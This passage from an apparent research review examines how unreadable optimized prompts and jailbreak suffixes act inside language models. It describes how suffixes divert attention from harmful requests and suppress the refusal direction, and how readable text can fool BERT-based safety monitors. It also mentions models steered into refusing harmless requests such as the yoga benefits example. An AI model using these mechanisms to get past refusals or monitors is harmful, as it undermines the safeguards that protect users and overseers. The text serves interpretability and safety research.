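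Interference is also the explanation that depends least on pixels. A language model turns tokens into activations, which are continuous quantities, so small effects can add up in them as they do in an image classifier. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using an activation of 4,096 numbers, so at least some overlap is unavoidable. But an attacker can change an image classifier's input in any direction, whereas a suffix can produce only activations that some string of tokens produces. The image experiments don't show how much protection this restriction gives.

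The findings of Li and colleagues suggest that the non-robust features governing refusal might come mostly from instruction training and have little to do with what the model learned about language before it. Pretraining resembles their tasks without labels, since the model predicts part of the data from the rest. Training a model to refuse is closer to learning from labels, with "refuse" and "comply" as the two classes. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues worked only with pictures, and non-robust features in text may not be as narrow. Comparing models before and after instruction training could test it.

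Of the image results, the human experiment applies least to nonsense prompts. Gaziv and colleagues showed people altered pictures for a fraction of a second. Someone who reads a request for help with a crime, followed by a line of gibberish, has time to ignore the gibberish and can still understand the request, which the gibberish leaves unchanged.

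## Experiments that replace ordinary prompts with unreadable ones

When gibberish follows a request for help with a crime, its effect is hard to separate from the model's refusal behavior. Experiments on harmless prompts avoid this problem. Researchers take an instruction such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", search for an unreadable string to replace it, and check whether the model responds as it did before. If it does, the string may still contain much of the original meaning in a form people overlook, or it may contain none.

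### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

Melamed and McCabe measure how well one prompt replaces another by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to its possible replies. If $p^*$ is the ordinary prompt, $p$ is the replacement and $d$ is a reply, the distance between the prompts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right]$$

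To estimate the distance between an ordinary prompt and its unreadable replacement, researchers have the model write many replies to the ordinary prompt, then average how much each reply's log probability drops under the replacement. The distance is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

Suppose that a model can only reply "yes" or "no". After the ordinary prompt the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the replacement they are 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is then

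$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.107 - 0.081 = 0.026 \text{ nats,}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two prompts gives 0.028, so the measure is not symmetric. It mostly penalises a replacement for making the original replies unlikely, and is more lenient about strange replies that the replacement adds.

Melamed and McCabe took 100 ordinary instructions and had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, write 100 replies to each. They then searched for strings that made those replies as likely as possible. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess each prompt from the replies. For an instruction about soil, GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which was 19.4 nats from the original, while the unreadable string found by the search was 3.7 nats away. The search ended closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in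 92% of cases when it started from that guess, and in 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

These distances are totals for whole replies. Spread over a reply of 100 tokens, 3.7 nats would make each token a little under 4% less likely, so the string is a close but imperfect substitute. GPT-4's guesses are also fairly easy to beat, because the measure covers wording as well as content, and a question about "my garden" may produce the same advice in different words.

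The strings worked on other models too. GPT-4, as the judge, gave the top mark for answering the original instruction to 75 of 100 replies from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 of 100 from GPT-4 itself, and 36 of 100 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. So the strings probably exploit more than some peculiarity of Vicuna.

A simpler explanation may be that the strings still contain words related to the original instructions. The one for the soil instruction contains "aerate", "soil", "ways" and the Hungarian word for "two". Another string, which replaced an instruction to create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform, kept the phrase "data model for a driver on a car". It was also the closest to its original of the five examples that Melamed and McCabe print, at 1.6 nats. The odd symbols seem to matter little. Melamed and McCabe also tried banning every token that did not occur in a body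 of English text, which removed almost half the vocabulary. The new strings were about as close to the originals as before.

### Why the search ends in gibberish

If a model responds mainly to the meaningful fragments in such a string, one may wonder why the search doesn't simply return a readable sentence. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that nothing in the search favours one. It looks for the prompt $q$ that maximises $P(a \mid q)$, the probability of the wanted answer $a$. But if we want to know which prompt someone probably wrote before getting that answer, Bayes' rule gives

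$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\,P(q),$$

where $P(q)$ is the probability of the prompt as a piece of text. The usual search drops $P(q)$ and so treats a sentence and a jumble of symbols as equally good candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. A search that is indifferent to readability will therefore almost always end on an unreadable string, whatever the model is responding to.

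Nando Tezoh and colleagues restored the $P(q)$ term and searched for prompts for 371 question-and-answer pairs, using a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The resulting prompts were mostly readable, and the model assigned the target answer only a modestly lower probability after them than after the original question. The ordinary search produced gibberish that raised the answer's probability above what it was after the original question. A language model that compared the results of four methods rated the readable prompts the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases.

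The readable prompts often differ in meaning from the originals, though. One is a question about who the most professional racing driver of the century is, while the original was about who won a particular Grand Prix. Melamed and McCabe tried the harder task of matching a whole range of replies, and rewarding readable text made their results worse. The strings found without the reward were closer to the original in 70% of cases. So readable prompts can have a similar effect to the original, but the best match for a given behaviour may still be unreadable. In either case, a string's unreadability mainly reflects how researchers searched for it and is poor evidence about what the model needs.

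### Questions about unreadable passages

A matching reply does not prove that a model has taken in the content of a string. Duan and colleagues tested this more directly by asking questions about their unreadable passages. GPT-3.5 had invented the facts in the passages, such as a company called EcoGardens launching a sustainable packaging initiative, so no model could answer from memory.

A model can answer many of these questions by spotting a name. If a string mentions one company and the question is which company launched something, the model needs to understand very little. The scoring also checked only for keywords. Duan and colleagues therefore added 100 easy arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, whose answers do not appear in the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

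| Model | Invented facts: readable | Unreadable | Shuffled | Arithmetic: readable | Unreadable | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 89 | 93 | 55 | 85 | 42 | 20 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 96 | 86 | 40 | 63 | 20 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 63 | 29 | 58 | 50 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 65 | 35 | 97 | 41 | 21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 93 | 73 | 100 | 75 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 93 | 73 | 91 | 53 | 32 |
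| GPT-4o | 98 | 88 | 61 | 95 | 53 | 25 |
| Average of the five not used in search | 98 | 80 | 54 | 88 | 54 | 27 |

All seven models did better with the unreadable versions than with the shuffled ones on both tests. The shuffled versions contain every word of the original, so having the right words is not enough to explain the scores. The search must have added something that helps a model relate those words to each other. Some models' pretraining data may have included the GSM8K problems, but that would have helped with the shuffled versions as well.

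The five models not used in the search still lost more than a third of their accuracy on arithmetic. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the problems' length and complexity, which made good unreadable versions harder to find. That may be right, but it also means that the method works best on tasks that require the least understanding.

This ability does not seem to come from instruction training. Duan and colleagues gave the arithmetic problems to versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that had only been pretrained, along with eight readable examples to show the answer format. The two models solved 38% and 42% of the unreadable problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the readable ones.

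### Nonsense or damaged English

In one of the passages, the stock price of GoldMine Inc. had increased by 20% last week. Its unreadable version is full of brackets, backslashes and pieces of German, but it also contains "stock", "price", "last", "Inc.", "week", "20%" and "Gold-Mine". A reader could guess most of the message from these words alone, though "increased" is missing. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep tokens from the original. When they excluded those tokens from the search, the results were much worse.

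The strings largely fail without the English words, which is the main weakness of the case for a hidden language. If the strings had a meaning that only models could use, they should work without those words. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can read badly damaged English than that they can read nonsense.

Consistent with this description, Duan and colleagues propose that a model first identifies the keywords in an unreadable prompt and then works out how they relate. To test the first step, they deleted one token at a time from the unreadable arithmetic problems and measured how much the final activation of Llama-3-8B changed. Deleting a token that also occurred in the original problem tended to change the activation more than deleting other tokens, which supports the idea that the noise has little effect on the model.

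The evidence for the second part is weaker. Duan and colleagues compared activations for the unreadable and readable versions of a passage and found that they became more alike as the model processed more of the question. Attention moves information only forwards, so the question cannot change the activations of the passage before it. The growing similarity must therefore arise at later positions, where both inputs contain the same question. Some of it would appear even if the model had extracted no meaning from the passage, and measuring how much would require a comparison with an unrelated passage.

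Duan and colleagues also translated activations from the middle layers back into tokens. When the input was "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", the decoded tokens included "receives", "a" and "salary" in something closer to the normal order. However, they had already removed the noise from this example by hand or by rule. Activations in a language model also partly encode what is likely to come next, and "a salary" is a natural guess after "receives". The model may have been predicting ordinary English without restoring the order of this sentence.

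Other research suggests that models can often recover the meaning of scrambled text without recovering its order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses scrambled fixed expressions, which have only one conventional order, whereas the words of most sentences can be arranged in several. Models frequently explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the order. This hardly matters for a stock phrase, which can be identified from its words alone, but it matters more in arithmetic. One of Duan and colleagues' problems involves seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with fourteen. To get the total of $7 \times 5 + 14 = 49$, a model has to connect each number with the right thing. Arithmetic scores dropped, as one would expect if models recover words more reliably than the relations between them.

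Models can also repair damage within words. *Word Form Matters* (2025) compared models' activations for a word and for the same word with its letters scrambled, and found that the models recovered the meaning progressively from layer to layer. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) started with ordinary prompts that contained worked examples and searched for better ones only by deleting parts of them. The remaining text was ungrammatical and made little sense, but on various tasks it performed as well as prompts from earlier optimization methods.

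Duan and colleagues compared the unreadable prompts with prompts shortened by deletion. When they kept only the most influential 70% of the tokens in each arithmetic problem, in their original order, four models solved 12% to 25% of the problems. The same models solved 41% to 75% with the unreadable versions. But in the starfish example, the shortened text has lost the number 14, so nobody could solve it, while the unreadable version keeps all three numbers. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the search preserved necessary information that the deletions removed.

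### Gibberish in place of instructions

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for strings that never had any connection with the task, and so could not be damaged English. They used newer models, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. They left the user's question readable and replaced only the general instructions that come before it. Some replacements were readable texts about unrelated matters. Others were mostly digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants, with just enough English to specify the answer's format.

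On GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, the largest model scored 55% with gibberish instructions, 54% with readable but irrelevant ones, and 41% with the best of seven standard prompts for reasoning. The two smallest models each scored 29% with gibberish, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 37% and 40% with their best standard prompts. Judging by the scores, the test probably had only about 90 questions, so small differences mean little, but the largest model's 14-point gain from gibberish over the best standard prompt is substantial.

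The question contained everything the model needed, and the remaining scraps of English specified how to present the answer, so we need not assume the gibberish contained instructions for doing science. A person could also do well on an exam with a garbled cover sheet. It is less clear why the largest model did better with gibberish than with sensible advice, and Batorski and colleagues leave the internal mechanism open.

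Batorski and colleagues also tried to make models always choose option A, a task where the question does not help. With the largest model, readable prompts on the theme of being first, which never mentioned the option, produced A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92% for a direct command and 57% for gibberish. Gibberish also did worse than the readable prompts with the three smaller models, though the gap was small for one of them. They conclude that steering a model to one specific output requires coherent language. Their search was small, and a longer one might find gibberish that works, but the result suggests that a prompt needs meaning when it has to supply content that is not available elsewhere.

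### Which tokens do the work

If models respond to a few meaningful fragments in an unreadable prompt, most of the prompt should be unnecessary. Researchers have come to apparently opposite conclusions about whether it is. Melamed and McCabe replaced individual tokens with a special placeholder for unknown text and measured the KL divergence from the unaltered prompt. Replacing a token usually had a greater effect in an unreadable prompt than in an ordinary one, and in several models nearly every token had some effect. They concluded that unreadable prompts depend on all of their tokens in a way that ordinary prompts do not.

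Rakotonirina and colleagues, by contrast, could delete about a fifth of the tokens, not counting the fillers. They removed the dispensable tokens from prompts for the pretrained model Pythia-6.9B, then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. For 76% of the remaining tokens, at least one substitute left the model's continuation exactly the same. The average number of such substitutes was 303.

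The two findings are compatible because the researchers tested tokens differently. Although tokens had 303 working substitutes on average, half had 15 or fewer. A substitute picked at random from the 10,000 would preserve the continuation only 0.15% of the time for a token with 15 working substitutes, and only 3% of the time for one with 303. Someone who tries a single placeholder, as Melamed and McCabe did, should therefore find nearly every token important. Rakotonirina and colleagues also point out this difference in method.

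The measures also differ. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the model's most likely continuation stayed the same, whereas KL divergence reflects any change in the probabilities. In the example with two replies, the shift from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a KL divergence of 0.026 nats, but "yes" remains the most likely reply, so the first measure shows no change. Melamed and McCabe also altered only the first six positions of each prompt, so in longer prompts the crucial last token stayed the same.

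Melamed and colleagues later repeated the test with KL divergence, but they deleted tokens instead of replacing them and covered the whole prompt. This time one token had a much larger effect than the rest. In a twenty-token prompt for a small model trained on children's stories, deleting the final full stop changed the output by 16.2 nats. Deleting the next most important token changed it by 2.8 nats, and the third by 0.7. Even 0.7 nats is more than 25 times the distance in the two-reply example, so most tokens in a prompt can still have some effect.

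Whether a prompt contains fillers may also depend on the kind of model. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 60% of the prompts they had made for the pretrained model OLMo-7B, but only 27% of those for its instruction-trained version. This comparison covers one pair of models, with about a hundred prompts for each, which is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. Still, most of the evidence for fillers comes from models without instruction training, so it may apply less well to chatbots.

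Cherepanova and Zou found that unreadable prompts are very fragile. They searched for strings of 20 tokens that made Llama-2 and Vicuna, two chat models from 2023, produce a particular sentence word for word. When the target sentences came from Wikipedia, the search succeeded in 66% of cases on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 40% on the Llama-2 model of the same size. Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of the successful prompts from working, and changing two stopped more than 90%. For Llama-2, deleting the punctuation stopped 97%.

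This test is stricter than the others because the model has to reproduce an entire sentence exactly. A readable prompt that spells out the sentence would usually fail too if someone changed a word of it, so the unreadable prompts' fragility is partly a result of the task. The fragility still distinguishes them from ordinary damaged English, which a reader can follow even after another word is lost.

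On average, the strings in this experiment shared only about two of their 20 tokens with the target sentence, and sharing more did not make success noticeably more likely. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never occurred in the sentences, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search had evidently found words associated with each kind of text. Cherepanova and Zou also measured how predictable each token was from the one before, using a scale on which lower scores mean more order. Random strings scored 13.35, ordinary prompts 12.06, and the unreadable prompts 13.08, about a fifth of the way from random strings to ordinary prompts.

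A model's training limits what unreadable prompts can make it produce. Cherepanova and Zou got a model to produce a random sequence of tokens in less than 3% of cases. They succeeded in 66% of cases with facts from the Harry Potter books, but in only 36% with a version of the model that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The prompts seem to work largely by drawing out text to which the model already assigns a high probability.

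Models also rely on a few fragments of ordinary prompts, so this reliance is not a special response to gibberish. When Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same deletions to English text from Wikipedia, they could remove 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation, often leaving a telegraphic list of words. As with unreadable prompts, the last token mattered most, and shuffling the tokens ruined the continuation. This does not mean that models ignore most of what they read, because a continuation of about eight tokens may not depend on much of the preceding text.

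The tokens in unreadable prompts sometimes combine as words do in a sentence. Rakotonirina and colleagues found a string that led the model to write about the largest city in Arizona. When they replaced the token "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the model wrote about the largest city in Canada. They found a weak tendency of this kind among the roughly 3% of replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of these, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, compared with 48% for the original token.

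### Different activations, similar replies

Two prompts can produce the same reply while the model processes them quite differently. Kervadec and colleagues examined this in 2023 with two pretrained OPT models of 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, both tiny by current standards. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. The larger model answered 46% of the questions correctly with machine-made prompts of five tokens, compared with 29% with prompts written by people. The two kinds of prompt had little overlap in the units they activated, and the model processed them differently to reach its answers. Human prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.66. Between human and machine-made prompts, the correlation was only 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger.

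Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language. They looked for units typical of one kind of prompt and checked which tokens activated them most. In the smaller model, units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why", "does" and "really", while those typical of machine-made prompts responded to programming terms and code fragments. This would fit the view that unreadable prompts bypass whatever the model uses to process language.

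The evidence for a separate pathway is thin, though. After filtering, only four units in each model counted as typical of machine-made prompts, while 14 in one model and 6 in the other counted as typical of human prompts. Kervadec and colleagues also noted that the difference shrank in the larger model, where the units typical of machine-made prompts responded to many more ordinary words and the overlap with human prompts was generally higher. Two models are too few to extrapolate from, but the pathway could exist mainly in small networks.

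Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models, 17 in all, with up to 3 billion weights and some of them instruction-trained. They trained simple classifiers to tell ordinary prompts from unreadable ones using a few activations, and the classifiers were highly accurate. Classifiers trained the same way to tell one set of ordinary prompts from another did little better than chance. So the models represent unreadable prompts differently from ordinary ones, even when they respond to both in much the same way.

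A classifier may detect a difference that the model does not use, so Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero and checked how much the model's predictions changed. In most layers, the predictions changed about equally for ordinary and unreadable prompts, although the researchers had expected a larger change for unreadable ones. The first and last layers of some models were exceptions. The similarity in most layers is evidence against the idea that unreadable prompts depend on a separate pathway.

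The convergence in the last few layers is weak evidence that the model found the same meaning in both prompts. The search had selected strings that produce nearly the same predictions as the original prompt, and a model computes its predictions from the last layer, so the two sets of predictions had to converge by the end either way. Convergence in the middle layers would have been better evidence of a shared meaning, but in instruction-trained models, the predictions diverged there. In pretrained models, the predictions already differed more in the early layers.

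Kervadec and colleagues also ran the same search on three untrained copies of the larger OPT model with random weights. In nearly all cases, the models got 0% of the answers right with the resulting prompts. Unreadable prompts for facts therefore depend on something the model acquires in training, not just on faults in the network's design. What it acquires could be knowledge of language or a fault that training creates.

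## Interventions inside the model: how a suffix stops a refusal

A model can process two prompts differently without the difference affecting its reply. To test whether a difference matters, researchers change an activation while the model is running, or stop one position from receiving information from another, and check whether the reply changes. These interventions are well suited to studying refusals, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a model has refused, and because a single quantity inside many chat models largely controls whether they refuse.

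### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified this quantity in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the chat-template tokens between the request and the reply. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

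$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmful}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}} x(t)$$

$x(t)$ is the activation that request $t$ produces at that layer and token. Requests differ in topic, length and wording, but averaging cancels most of these differences unless they correlate with harmfulness. Suppose each activation had two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the groups.

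A model with 30 layers and five template tokens after the request would yield 150 of these differences. Arditi and colleagues tried each one on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on the model's other behaviour. Choosing the best of many candidates can make a result look stronger than it is, but they ran their main tests on requests they had not used to find or choose the direction.

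Arditi and colleagues call the result the refusal direction. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations, the models refused far less often and wrote harmful content. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. One model refused to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, writing that yoga can be dangerous.

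In instruction training, the Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse from example answers, and the Gemma and Llama models learned to refuse from preferences between answers. The direction controlled refusal in both groups, so it doesn't depend on one particular training method.

What the direction represents is much less clear. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they say it could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. The answer about yoga suggests danger, but models usually cite danger when they explain a refusal, so the answer may only show that the model had started to refuse. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the difference between the two averages may reflect style as well as content.

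The interventions also don't show what activates the refusal direction. It could be the harmfulness of what the user wants, or words that often occur in harmful requests. Kim and Kim's model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its refusal direction might well have controlled refusal as expected but been activated by the wording of the request rather than by any harm in it.

### The same direction when a suffix follows

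Attention moves information only forwards, so the activations at the positions of a request for a defamatory article are the same whether or not a gibberish suffix follows. The suffix can only change how much information from the request later positions collect, or add information of its own.

Arditi and colleagues studied what happens at those later positions in the smallest of their models, Qwen 1.8B Chat, using a single suffix that worked on many requests. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each of them three times: alone, with the suffix, and with a newly drawn random string of the same length. At the last position before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation $x$ and the refusal direction $r$:

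$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\|x\|\,\|r\|}$$

The similarity was very high for the harmful requests alone and remained high when a random string followed. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests, so not just any appended nonsense produces the effect. The result also fits only the milder forms of the fault reading. The suffix moved the activation along the one direction that matters most for refusal, to a value that ordinary, harmless requests produce. The rest of the activation may still have been unusual.

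An activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction can fall even if its refusal component hasn't shrunk. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6, with the direction (1, 0). If a suffix adds (0, 8), the activation becomes (3, 12) and the similarity drops to 0.24, although the component along the direction is still 3. Arditi and colleagues also measured how much individual parts of the network added along the refusal direction. This measurement avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by the length of the whole activation.

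The parts that mattered were attention heads. Each layer contains several heads, and each head gathers information from earlier positions independently of the others. To decide how much to take from position $j$, a head computes a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so more weight on one part of a prompt means less on the rest. Arditi and colleagues selected the eight heads that added most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Normally, most of these heads' attention was on the request. When the optimized suffix followed, much of that attention moved to the suffix, and the heads added far less to the refusal direction. Random strings had no comparable effect on the heads' output.

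Because the attention weights have a fixed sum, a suffix can weaken a request's influence without contradicting it or even relating to it. Suppose a head gives the request a score of 2 and the template a score of 0. The request then receives $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88% of the weight. If a suffix with a score of 3 comes between them, the request's share falls to 26% and the suffix receives 71%, although the request's score is unchanged.

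This mechanism could explain how a meaningless string stops a refusal. But Arditi and colleagues only observed the shift in attention. They did not move attention back to the request to see whether the refusal returned, so the shift could in principle accompany the real cause without being it. They describe the analysis as preliminary and note that it covers one model and one suffix.

### Cutting the route from the suffix to the template

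Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made the missing interventions and worked on a much larger scale. (A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model past its refusals.) They tested 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful requests on Gemma2-2B, a chat model with about two billion weights, and then checked their findings on two other models. The suffixes are not independent, because they come from 300 searches and many are intermediate versions that a search later improved.

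The chat template's tokens come between the suffix and the reply, so the suffix can affect the reply by two routes. The model can carry information from the suffix to the template tokens and from there into the reply, or it can draw on the suffix directly as it writes. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow from the suffix to the template tokens and left the rest of the network unchanged, the model went back to refusing.

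Part of this result follows from the network's design. If the block covers every layer and every template token, nothing from the suffix can reach the activation that produces the first token of the reply, so the reply has to begin more or less as it would have without the suffix. The later tokens are more informative, because the model could still use the suffix directly when it wrote them, but this did not reverse the refusal. That agrees with other evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

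Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the reverse test, copying activations at the template tokens from cases where a suffix had worked into cases where one had failed. Many of the failed attacks then succeeded. Changing the activations at a few fixed tokens thus seems to be nearly all a suffix has to do. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow because it acts so close to the start of the reply.

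Both experiments give good evidence of where the effect travels, but neither is much evidence about whether the suffix means anything to the model. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and then adds, in plain English, "Actually, just tell me how to keep burglars out." A helpful model should answer. The second sentence could influence the start of the reply only through the same template tokens. Blocking that flow would bring back the refusal, and copying the template activations into a case that ended in refusal would probably lead to an answer. The results would look just like those for gibberish, even though the sentence worked entirely through its meaning.

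The blocking experiment is ambiguous in another way. Blocking a template token from receiving information from the suffix removes whatever the suffix would have added, and it may also leave the token more attention for the request. Either effect could bring back the refusal, and telling them apart requires knowing how much the suffix contributes.

### How much of the information comes from the suffix

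Attention weights are a poor guide to this, since a head can give a token a large weight and still take almost nothing from it, if the information stored there is close to zero. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what each part of the input adds to the activation at a template token. Let $c_{\text{req}}$, $c_{\text{suf}}$ and $c_{\text{tem}}$ be the amounts that attention brings in from the request, the suffix and the template, and let $c$ be their sum. The dominance score of a part $p$ is its share of the total, measured along the direction of the total:

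$$D_p = \frac{c_p \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}$$

Suppose that the request contributes (1, 0), the suffix (3, 1) and the template (0, 1). The total is (4, 2), and its squared length is $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$. The shares are then

$$D_{\text{req}} = \frac{4}{20} = 0.2, \qquad D_{\text{suf}} = \frac{12 + 2}{20} = 0.7, \qquad D_{\text{tem}} = \frac{2}{20} = 0.1.$$

The shares add up to 1, but a single share can be negative or greater than 1. If one part contributes (−1, 0) and another (3, 1), the total is (2, 1) and the shares are −0.4 and 1.4. A negative share means the part's component along the total points in the opposite direction.

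Ben-Tov and colleagues compared suffixes found by search with five other kinds of suffix and found that the optimized ones were unusually dominant. We learn more about the nature of the strings from this comparison than from the blocking experiment. The result fits better with the fault reading, in which attention leaves the range that ordinary text produces, than with the idea that an optimized suffix is simply a persuasive sentence in a language people can't read. Such a sentence would probably contribute about as much as other text in the same place.

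The argument isn't decisive. The search keeps whatever works best, so it may have selected extreme examples of a kind of string that would look normal in milder versions. An equally hard search for the most effective readable sentence might also produce one with an extreme share. The score also measures only how much a suffix contributes, not what it contributes, so a suffix with a share of 0.7 could be supplying a clear instruction or noise.

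Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on many requests and others on only a few. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 on Gemma2 and 0.62 on Qwen2.5. This makes sense if differences between requests have little effect on the total when the suffix is dominant. In the worked example, replacing the request with one that contributes (0, 1) instead of (1, 0) changes the total from (4, 2) to (3, 3). The two totals still point in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the suffix were a tenth as strong, at (0.3, 0.1), the same replacement would change the total from (1.3, 1.1) to (0.3, 2.1), and the similarity would be 0.75.

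These correlations leave most of the variation unexplained, since their squares are only 0.30 and 0.38. They may also partly reflect how far each search had progressed. A version from early in a search is likely to be both less dominant and less effective than the finished suffix, even if dominance is not what makes a suffix effective.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found firmer evidence by selectively weakening this mechanism in the model. The suffixes' success rate fell by at least half, while the model lost very little usefulness on other tasks. This suggests that the suffixes depend largely on their dominance, and that ordinary requests don't require anything similar.

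A suffix that works on hundreds of different requests cannot contain a hidden message tailored to any one of them. It could still contain a general message, such as an order to answer whatever came before. Readable text can also work on many requests, so we cannot tell from the number of requests a suffix affects whether it has a meaning.

The findings on attention also depend on where the string is placed. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that when an optimized string came before the request, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request even though the model complied. Unlike a suffix, a string in that position can change the request's activations. Drawing attention away from the request is therefore only one of the ways gibberish can stop a refusal.

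### Attention sinks

Language models constantly give attention to tokens with little meaning, so their heavy attention to gibberish is less odd than it may seem. Gu, Pang and colleagues found that every autoregressive language model they examined, including small ones, gave the first token of a text a large share of attention even when it was unimportant to the meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

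MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains the pattern by the fact that a head's attention weights must add up to a fixed total. If no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it goes to the first few tokens. When the lab removed old tokens from long conversations to save memory, the models wrote gibberish once the first tokens were gone. Keeping just four of them, whatever they were, let the models handle texts of more than four million tokens. Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, likewise treat sinks as useful to a model.

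A token can thus be vital to a network's operation without representing anything about the text. The first token of a conversation, for example, matters because of how attention works, not because it cues any particular answer. This is easy to miss if we only ask whether a feature has meaning.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) connects this ordinary behaviour with suffixes. The tokens in optimized suffixes tend to become sinks, drawing a disproportionate amount of attention from the tokens after them. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised the suffixes' success rate by up to 276%, and reducing their influence lowered it by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 84% would take a suffix from working on half of all requests to working on 8% of them. The pattern held across several models and several methods of finding suffixes.

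These experiments change the attention that Arditi and colleagues only observed, and they point to the same refusal direction. Unlike sinks that only absorb spare attention, the sinks in suffixes alter later activations. At each layer they shift the activation slightly along the refusal direction, away from refusing, and the shifts accumulate. If a harmful request would normally produce a refusal component of 10, and each of 20 layers reduced it by 0.4, only 2 would remain at the end, though no single layer would look seriously disturbed. The weak cues in the image experiments added up in a similar way.

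This account fits the fault reading fairly well, because the suffix exploits a by-product of how attention works. But it doesn't explain why the sinks in a suffix shift the activation along the refusal direction when ordinary sinks don't. Text is full of ordinary sinks, including punctuation and the template's own tokens, and models normally still refuse harmful requests. The search must have found tokens that cause the shift, but their effect might come from an accident of the network's weights or from something the model learned about those tokens in training.

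### Neurons that produce the signal

Attention only moves information between positions, so if a suffix sends a signal that weakens refusal into the template tokens, another part of the network must have produced that signal first. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) traces it to the neurons in each layer that process every position separately.

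The study examines classifiers rather than chatbots. Its four models, all from the BERT family, are smaller language models that read a text and assign it a label. Developers use such classifiers as safety monitors to flag harmful text. The researchers replaced activations in one part of the network after another and recorded how the label changed. In all four, the signal first formed in early-layer neurons at the suffix positions, and attention then carried it to the other positions.

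Independent searches ended up activating the same small set of neurons. The researchers could tell what kinds of text these neurons responded to, and used this to write readable examples that fooled the classifiers. These examples also worked on NemoGuard, a set of safety monitors about ten times as large.

Among the studies of what happens inside networks, this one gives the best evidence for the meaningless-feature reading. If each suffix exploited its own accidental weakness, we would not expect independent searches to find the same neurons, and people could not have used those neurons to work out how to write an ordinary-looking text with the same effect. Success on larger monitors suggests that the features come from the data or the task rather than one network's weights. The features can still be meaningless in the relevant sense even though people can read the new examples. The sentence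 classifiers of Wallace and colleagues, for example, used the readable word "nobody" as a shortcut.

The study argues against explaining suffixes by attention alone, but its two stages are compatible with what Ben-Tov and colleagues found. They showed that a suffix's effect has to pass through the template tokens, and this result doesn't depend on attention creating the effect. The neurons could supply the signal, and attention could carry it to where the reply begins.

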